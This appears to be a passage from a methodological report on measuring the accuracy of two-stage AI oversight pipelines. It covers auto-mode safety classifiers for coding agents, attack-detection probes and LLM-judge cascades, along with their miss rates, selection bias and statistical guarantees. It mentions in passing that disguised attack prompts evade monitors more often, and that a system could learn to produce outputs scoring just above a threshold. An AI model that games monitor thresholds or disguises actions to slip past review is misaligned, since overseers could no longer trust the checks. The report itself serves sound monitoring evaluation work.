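The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It is useful for choosing thresholds, but Flash's accuracy on the prompts it received can't be calculated from it. The recalls in the table suggest this accuracy could vary widely. Flash caught 91.4% of short attack prompts but only 79.4% of those that another model had rewritten as stories to hide their purpose. If the probe's uncertain cases are mainly disguised attacks, Flash's score on the plain ones would greatly overestimate its accuracy on the prompts it received.

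Anthropic reported figures for Claude Code's auto mode from which we can calculate how often the second stage missed dangerous actions that reached it. Of the 52 real dangerous actions, the first stage flagged 93.4% and both stages together blocked 83%, so the second stage let through about 11% of those it received. The same calculation gives 4% for synthetic attempts to leak data. More of the misses came from the second stage than from the first, even though the second stage reasons more carefully.

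The second stage exists mainly to reduce false alarms. The first stage flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the full pipeline blocked only 0.4%, so the second stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about 99% of the actions reaching the second stage would be harmless, and its overall accuracy on them would be about 95%. That figure would barely reflect the 11% of dangerous actions it let through. Anthropic doesn't report how the second stage would have judged actions that the first stage allowed, so its accuracy gap is unknown.

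The 52 real actions are also a selected set, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, just as biopsy records omit cancers in patients whose scans looked normal. If the unnoticed actions are also harder for the monitor to recognise, its true miss rate is higher than 17%. The sample is also small, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere between about 9% and 30%.

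In a later test, Anthropic avoided this selection by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

In the published counts, auto mode let through 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. Their overall refusal rate of 13.6% would therefore greatly overestimate the share of auto mode's misses that they would catch. People who were looking for dangerous commands would presumably do better than testers who didn't know what the study was measuring.

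### Why records from routine use are hard to interpret

Suppose an organisation's records show that its ordinary reviewers are right on 95% of routine cases and its specialists on 85% of escalated ones. This 10-point difference doesn't measure how much less accurate the specialists are on escalated cases than on routine ones, because different people judged the two groups. If the specialists would have been right on 98% of the routine cases, their accuracy gap is 13 points. Later checks may also miss more errors in one group than in the other. If they find every error on escalated cases but only half of those on routine cases, the ordinary reviewers are really right on 90% of routine cases, and the difference between the two groups is 5 points instead of 10.

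Anthropic's study of real Claude Code sessions combines these difficulties. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may keep manual approval because they work on systems where mistakes are more serious. The reviewer also differs, since a person approves actions under manual approval and a classifier does so in auto mode.

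Nobody graded the sessions that were never flagged. If the safety systems had flagged 3% of manual sessions and 10% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have turned up in 0.19% of all manual sessions and 0.24% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the comparison. These flagging rates are hypothetical, but they are compatible with the two published percentages.

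## Testing a whole pipeline without the bias

Routine records rarely show how each overseer would have done on the cases the other decided. An organisation can find out by running an offline replay on a random sample of its real workload, drawn before anyone has judged the cases. Both overseers judge every sampled case, and a trusted judge who sees neither verdict supplies the reference labels.

This measures composite accuracy without assuming anything about how the two overseers' errors are related. The same sample gives the stronger overseer's benchmark accuracy and its accuracy on escalated cases.

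Measuring only composite accuracy takes less work, because the stronger overseer judges only the sampled cases that the weaker one escalates. This helps when the stronger overseer is a person. In the galaxy experiment, people's accuracy changed with the mix of images, so reviewers should see the escalated cases in their ordinary queue. If the organisation also wants the reviewers' benchmark accuracy, it can have them judge a sample of the full workload in a separate session.

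Labels are often the main expense, and a simple random sample uses most of them on retained cases. Suppose a workload of 100,000 cases has the same proportions as the three-band example, so the weaker overseer escalates 18,000. A random sample of 1,820 cases would include about 328 escalated ones. The organisation could instead run the weaker overseer on the whole workload first, draw 1,000 escalated and 820 retained cases, and weight the two groups by their true sizes. The table gives the expected results with approximate 95% margins.

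| | 1,820 cases at random | 1,000 escalated and 820 retained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Composite accuracy | 91.6% ± 1.3 | 91.6% ± 1.3 |
| Stronger overseer's benchmark accuracy | 93.3% ± 1.1 | 93.3% ± 1.1 |
| Its accuracy on escalated cases | 77.7% ± 4.5 | 77.7% ± 2.6 |
| Accuracy gap | 15.6 points ± 3.8 | 15.6 points ± 2.3 |

For the same number of labels, the second design measures the whole pipeline about as precisely and the accuracy gap much more precisely.

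### Comparing the pipeline with its alternatives

An organisation usually wants to know whether the pipeline is better than sending every case to the stronger overseer. It should test both on the same cases, because most of the sampling error cancels when they are compared. For each case, let d be 1 if only the pipeline is right, −1 if only the stronger overseer is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of d is the difference in accuracy, and its margin of error depends mainly on how many cases have a nonzero d. Every escalated case has d = 0, because the pipeline uses the stronger overseer's verdict there.

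On the RewardBench pairs, the cascade from JEV to GPT-6 was 1.3 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone. If the two accuracies had come from separate samples of 1,500 pairs, the margin of error would have been about 1.8 points, too wide to rule out that the two were equally accurate. Li and colleagues used a paired comparison, which gives an interval of 0.5 to 2.0 points. They computed their intervals by resampling whole source questions, because two items drawn from the same question aren't independent.

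The other useful comparison is with random escalation at equal cost, which shows whether the deferral rule is worth having. The random baseline should match the cascade's spending, not the number of cases it escalates. Across all 4,850 items, the JEV cascade escalated 23% but cost 33% as much as running GPT-6 on everything, mostly because the items it escalated were more expensive than average. For the same money, random escalation could have sent nearly a third of the items to GPT-6, and its accuracy would have been 89.0%, compared with 90.2% for the cascade. When the evidence-inference cascade escalated half its prompts, it would have done no better than random escalation at equal cost.

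### What a pipeline's own logs can identify

Many organisations will have logs before they have a designed sample. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) works out what such logs can establish. It models escalation as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial. Each case has two potential outcomes: whether the final verdict would be right if the weaker overseer decided, and whether it would be right if the stronger one did.

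In their first scenario, which fits most cascades, the weaker overseer gives a verdict on every case and the stronger one only on escalated cases. Once an escalated case has a reference label, both of its potential outcomes are known. Escalation has an effect of +1 if it replaces a wrong verdict with a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if both verdicts are right or both are wrong. The average effect over the escalated cases is the stronger overseer's accuracy on them minus the weaker overseer's.

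Studies more often report how much the pipeline improves on the weaker overseer alone, which is a smaller number:

pipeline's accuracy − weaker overseer's accuracy = p × (average effect on escalated cases).

For JEV and GPT-6, the average effect is 75.0% − 67.7%, or 7.3 points. Multiplying this by the escalation rate of 22.8% gives an improvement of 1.7 points for the whole pipeline. An organisation deciding whether a reviewer's time is well spent needs the 7.3-point figure, because it is the average benefit per escalated case.

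Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferral methods on one synthetic and four real datasets. On posts that might contain hate speech, the best method's average effect was 1.9 points when people judged every post and 29.5 points when they judged only the tenth that the method chose. Whenever the method deferred more than about 30% of the galaxy photographs, people did worse than the model on the ones they received.

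The average effect can also differ between groups of people. On chest X-rays, deferring a fifth of the images improved accuracy on the deferred images of men by 26 points, while the effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral helped male patients but not female ones, which is a strong conclusion to draw from only about 180 deferred images. An organisation can easily run the same check on its own logs.

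The first scenario doesn't give the accuracy gap, because the stronger overseer has still judged none of the retained cases.

### Comparing cases on either side of the threshold

Sometimes the weaker overseer's verdicts on escalated cases are missing too. A company might withhold them from an outside auditor, or running the model on those cases might cost too much. Palomba and colleagues' second scenario uses a regression discontinuity design, a method that dates from a 1960 study of scholarships. If the threshold is 0.9, a case with a confidence of 0.899 goes to the stronger overseer and one with 0.901 does not, but the two are probably about equally difficult. Any sudden change in the accuracy of the final verdicts at 0.9 should be due to the change of overseer.

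To estimate the effect, the analyst fits one curve to accuracy on the escalated side and another on the retained side, then compares their values at the threshold:

effect at the threshold = accuracy approached from the escalated side − accuracy approached from the retained side.

If accuracy approaches 85% on retained cases as confidence falls to 0.9, and 90% on escalated cases as confidence rises to 0.9, then escalating a case near that threshold raises its chance of a correct verdict by 5 percentage points.

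The method assumes continuity, meaning that neither overseer's expected accuracy would jump at the threshold if that overseer judged the cases on both sides. A reviewer who takes extra care with a case because the pipeline escalated it would break this assumption. So would a system that has learned to produce outputs scoring just above 0.9. Nobody can verify continuity directly, because each overseer's outcomes are missing on one side, but some tests can reveal a violation. Neither the number of cases nor features fixed beforehand, such as length or language, should jump at the threshold. An analyst can also look for jumps at false thresholds, where the overseer doesn't change.

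The estimate applies only at the threshold. An effect of 5 points at a threshold of 0.9 doesn't show how accurate the stronger overseer is on cases with a confidence of 0.55, which may be the hardest ones it receives. The estimate does help with adjusting the threshold. If escalation is free, a positive effect suggests escalating slightly more cases and a negative one slightly fewer. If each escalation has a cost, the effect should equal that cost at the best threshold. In Palomba and colleagues' synthetic data, the effect was close to zero at the threshold where the system's overall accuracy peaked.

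Most of the estimates on their real datasets were not statistically significant. Only cases near the threshold contribute much, and distinguishing 85% from 90% accuracy with 80% power takes about 700 labelled cases on each side, by a standard calculation. The method also needs confidence scores that vary smoothly. If a model reports a confidence of 85 or 90 and rarely anything in between, almost no cases fall just below a threshold of 90.

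An organisation that has used several thresholds can learn more from its logs. If the same model and similar reviewers worked under thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95, the organisation can identify the effect across that whole range, provided accuracy varies with confidence in a similar way in both sets of logs.

### Estimating accuracy on cases an overseer never judged

*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) addresses a related problem. Suppose a company offers a free image classifier that declines some images and a paid version that always answers. A customer who has tried only the free version wants to know how accurate the paid one would be. The paper defines a classifier's counterfactual score as its expected score if it had not been allowed to decline, and treats the declined predictions as missing data.

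They point out that a two-stage cascade can be analysed as a pair of such classifiers, each declining the cases the other decides. The stronger overseer's counterfactual score is then its benchmark accuracy on the organisation's own workload, the figure missing from ordinary logs.

Estimating the score from logs requires two conditions. The first, called missing at random, is that among cases with the same recorded contents, whether the overseer judges a case is unrelated to whether it would be right. Choe and colleagues prove that this holds for a classifier if the test cases are independent of its training data, because the classifier can't use labels it wasn't trained on. In a cascade, the condition can fail if someone escalates cases for unrecorded reasons, as the doctors did when they ordered biopsies because a patient looked unwell.

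The second condition is positivity. Every kind of case must have at least some fixed chance, however small, of reaching the overseer. A cascade with a fixed threshold violates this condition. If the threshold is 0.9, for example, a case with a confidence of 0.97 never reaches the stronger overseer. In the three-band example, the stronger overseer is right on about 140 of the 180 cases it receives, but it could be right on none or all of the 820 retained cases. Its benchmark accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 96%, and collecting more cases from the same pipeline would not narrow this range.

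When both conditions hold, Choe and colleagues recommend a doubly robust estimator. For each case, let m be a prediction of the stronger overseer's chance of being right, and let q be the probability that the case reaches it. As before, G is 1 if the case does reach it and 0 if not, and S is 1 if the overseer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The estimate is the average over all cases of

m + (G / q) × (S − m).

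The first term is the prediction. The second corrects it using the cases the overseer judged, weighted by inverse probability as in an audit. Suppose m is 0.9 and q is 0.01. A case that the overseer doesn't judge contributes 0.9, one that it gets right contributes 10.9, and one that it gets wrong contributes −89.1. If the overseer is right on 80% of such cases, these contributions average 0.8, so the incorrect prediction of 0.9 doesn't bias the estimate.

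The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it works if either the probabilities or the predictions are accurate. Choe and colleagues tested it on 1,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 points each, comparing two classifiers that declined the points near their decision boundaries. The classifiers' true accuracies across all points were 86% and 74%, but they scored 86% and 81% on the points they answered. With flexible models supplying the probabilities and predictions, the 95% intervals missed the true difference in 5% of runs, the intended rate. Intervals based on predictions alone missed it in at least 64% of runs. Weighting by probability without predictions gave intervals about twice as wide as the doubly robust ones.

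When linear models were used to estimate both the probabilities and the predictions, both were inaccurate, so the doubly robust intervals did not contain the true difference in any run. An organisation that sets the escalation probabilities can avoid this failure because it knows q exactly.

In one test on photographs, the estimator gave the right answer even though both classifiers used fixed thresholds. Choe and colleagues attribute this to luck, since the two classifiers happened to decline similar images and would have scored similarly on them.

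### Escalating a few cases at random

Choe and colleagues suggest satisfying positivity by having an evaluator and a vendor agree on a minimum probability that the classifier will answer. Palomba and colleagues reject this approach for deferral systems, calling a random rule impractical and unethical because real systems don't send cases to a human expert at random.

Their objection is strongest against a rule that might randomly keep a difficult case from the expert. A patient who needs a specialist shouldn't be denied one to improve an estimate. But the stronger overseer can be measured without such a rule if the pipeline still escalates every case below the threshold and adds a small random share of the cases above it. Measuring the weaker overseer doesn't require withholding difficult cases either, as long as its verdict on every case is recorded.

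In the workload of 100,000 cases, escalating a random 1% of the retained cases would add 820 to the 18,000 that the stronger overseer already judges, an increase of less than 5%. Once they have reference labels, these cases can serve as the 820 retained cases in the second design above, so the pipeline would collect the data for that design as it ran.

Random escalation still has drawbacks. An extra case may delay an urgent one if reviewers have no spare time, and a coding agent may have to wait for an answer. Somebody may read a private conversation that no person would otherwise have seen. The stronger overseer can also be worse on retained cases, as Gemma probably was on many of the evidence-inference prompts. An organisation can avoid the delay and the risk of a worse decision by acting on the weaker overseer's verdict and getting the stronger overseer's later, for measurement only.

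A later verdict may be less suitable for measuring a person, who might take less care if they know the decision has already been made. Reviewers therefore shouldn't be able to tell which cases are random, and there should be too few random cases to change the mix of their queue much.

### Choosing the threshold on separate data

An organisation should choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and score the pipeline on another, to avoid the bias from reporting the best result on a single sample.

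Li and colleagues compare two rules for making the choice. Both try each threshold on a fixed list, calculate the paired difference d for every case, and pick the threshold that escalates the fewest cases while keeping the loss of accuracy within 2 points. The point rule requires only that the average difference in the sample, d̄, be at least −0.02. The lower-bound rule allows for sampling error by requiring

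d̄ − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of labelled cases. If no threshold qualifies, the pipeline escalates everything.

Suppose the cascade loses two verdicts out of 100 that the stronger overseer would have got right, and gains none. Then d̄ is −0.02, which satisfies the point rule. But s is about 0.14, so the lower bound is −0.043 and a stricter threshold is needed under the second rule.

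Li and colleagues measured how often each rule fails by repeatedly drawing small samples from 1,850 pairs of answers, choosing a threshold on each sample and scoring it on the remaining pairs. The point rule's choice lost more than 2 points in 40% to 50% of the draws, and larger samples didn't help. The lower-bound rule's choice lost that much in about 5% of draws with 96 labels, or 0.6% when RewardBench and JudgeBench had separate thresholds. These rates are optimistic for a new workload, because the samples and the test pairs came from the same pool.

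The lower-bound rule is also unreliable when the sample contains no losses or gains, because s is then zero and the bound is exactly zero, however few labels there are. By the rule of three, a sample of 100 cases without a loss is still compatible with a true loss rate of 3%. Ruling out a 2% loss rate would take about 150 cases without a loss.

Li and colleagues tested the whole procedure on two new workloads where JEV was weak, and fixed the protocol before running any model. One workload used pairs from PPE, a benchmark covering knowledge, mathematics, science, code and instruction following. The other used JudgeBench pairs whose answers came from a different model than those in the earlier pairs. For each workload, they chose a threshold on 100 pairs with the lower-bound rule and ran the cascade live on the rest. Afterwards, GPT-6 also judged the pairs that JEV had kept.

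| Workload | Pairs | Threshold | Escalated | JEV alone right | Cascade right | GPT-6 alone right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE | 400 | 0.95 | 68% | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| JudgeBench | 170 | 0.99 | 89% | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Both | 570 | | 74% | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 exactly and cost about a quarter less. A threshold of 0.9 would have escalated 60% of the pairs, cut the cost by 38% and lost about half a point.

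This is good evidence that the rule escalates more when the weaker overseer is less reliable. But the comparison depends entirely on the 147 pairs that JEV kept, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.7 to +0.7 points. The test was also unlikely to reveal an accuracy gap. The published figures imply that GPT-6 was right on about 89% of the escalated pairs, only 1 point below its overall accuracy. With 74% of pairs escalated and GPT-6 wrong on 9.8% of all pairs, the gap couldn't have exceeded 3.4 points.

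### Guarantees that cover only the judged cases

Some methods choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. Jung and colleagues introduced one for cascades of AI judges that compare two answers. Their cascade may abstain if no judge is confident enough. For a judge with confidence c(x) on case x and a threshold λ, the guarantee is

P(the judge agrees with people on x, given that c(x) ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

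Here α is the rate of disagreement the user will accept. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ, because an unrepresentative calibration sample (the labelled cases used to set the threshold) can produce a bad threshold.

The method starts with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the calibration cases above it. It then uses the exact binomial distribution to calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. The method lowers the threshold slightly and repeats this until the bound exceeds α, then keeps the previous threshold. With α and δ both at 10%, a threshold passes with no disagreements in 22 cases, or with up to 14 in 200. Because the bound is exact, it avoids the weakness of the lower-bound rule in samples without losses.

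Jung and colleagues tested the method on pairs of summaries with a target of 90% agreement. The cascade met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the guarantee set by δ. When they instead used GPT-4 alone and chose the lowest threshold that met the target in the calibration sample, with no allowance for sampling error, GPT-4 met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

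The guarantee applied only to the cases that the cascade judged, which were 55.7% of the total. Somebody still has to decide the other 44.3%, and these are likely to be harder. If a person agreed with the reference labels on 70% of them, overall agreement would be

0.557 × 90% + 0.443 × 70% = 81%.

Quoting the 90% for the whole workload would repeat the naive estimate's mistake. In a test on chatbot answers with an 85% target, the cascade judged 63.2% of the cases.

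The guarantee also requires the calibration cases to come from the same distribution as the later ones. Jung and colleagues relaxed this condition by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. This result is encouraging for an organisation that expects to judge a new model's answers to familiar questions, but they didn't change the kind of question or the people who supplied the labels.

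With more than two answers to choose from, higher confidence may not go with higher agreement. A judge has to divide its probability among all the answers, so even the best of 20 may receive little. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) measured how often a higher confidence threshold went with lower agreement. For one judge comparing summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons between thresholds with five candidates and 34% with 20. A method that lowers the threshold step by step can't work reliably when higher thresholds go with lower agreement this often.

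They therefore split the decision into two stages. The first makes a shortlist that contains the answer people prefer with probability at least 1 − α. To set its length, the method looks at where the judge ranked the preferred answer in each calibration case. With 99 calibration cases and α at 10%, it sorts these ranks from best to worst and takes the 90th. If that rank is 3, every shortlist contains the judge's top three answers. The second stage picks one answer if its lead over the rest of the shortlist is large enough, and otherwise abstains. If ε is the accepted error rate for this choice when the preferred answer is on the shortlist, the combined guarantee is

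P(the judge agrees with people, given that it decides) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α).

With both rates at 5%, this is about 90%. But the shortlist's guarantee is an average over all cases, while the combined guarantee covers only the cases the second stage accepts. If the shortlist missed the preferred answer more often than average in those cases, the combined guarantee could fail. Li, Zhou and colleagues assume that a larger lead makes a missing answer less likely. Their data support this assumption, but they don't prove it.

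### When a pipeline needs new measurements

The stronger overseer's accuracy on escalated cases depends on the whole pipeline, so it can change even if the stronger overseer doesn't. For example, moving the threshold changes which cases that overseer receives. If both overseers have judged a full sample, the organisation can replay the pipeline at the new threshold.

Ordinary logs are less flexible. If the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.8, they already contain the weaker overseer's verdicts on the cases in between. But if it rises to 0.95, the stronger overseer will receive cases it has never judged, so its accuracy on them is unknown.

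Replacing the weaker overseer changes which mistakes the first stage makes and what its confidence means. With GPT-6 as the second stage, Li and colleagues applied the point rule to the same 96 pairs and got thresholds of 0.9 for JEV and 0.6 for Gemini 3 Flash. On new JudgeBench pairs, the cascade starting with JEV was 0.7 points less accurate than GPT-6 alone, and the one starting with Gemini was 4.4 points less accurate.

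Even the way a program asks a question can change the probabilities the same model gives. Li and colleagues asked JEV about 48 examples both as a choice between labels and as a yes-or-no question, and the probabilities differed by an average of 0.055. A difference of that size could move a case from 0.87 to above 0.9, so the pipeline would no longer escalate it.

A new workload can require a very different threshold. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, the JEV cascade didn't need to escalate anything on RewardBench, but it had to escalate 11% of items on HaluEval and 90% on JudgeBench. An organisation can watch for changes in the escalation rate and in the kinds of cases that arrive, but a steady rate doesn't prove that accuracy has stayed the same. The organisation therefore needs a fresh labelled sample after any deliberate change to the pipeline, and at regular intervals in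 case the workload has changed unnoticed.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should give the following figures, with sample sizes and margins of error where they apply:

- the escalation rate, and the share of cases left without a verdict if the pipeline can abstain;
- the weaker overseer's accuracy on retained cases and on escalated cases;
- the stronger overseer's accuracy on escalated cases;
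- the stronger overseer's accuracy on a random sample of the same workload, which gives the accuracy gap;
- the composite error rate, with separate rates for wrong approvals and wrong refusals;
- the paired difference in accuracy from the stronger overseer alone, and the difference from random escalation at equal cost;
- the share of contested reference labels, and the composite error rate with those cases counted as right and as wrong;
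- the threshold, the number of labels used to choose it, the versions of both overseers and the dates of the sample.
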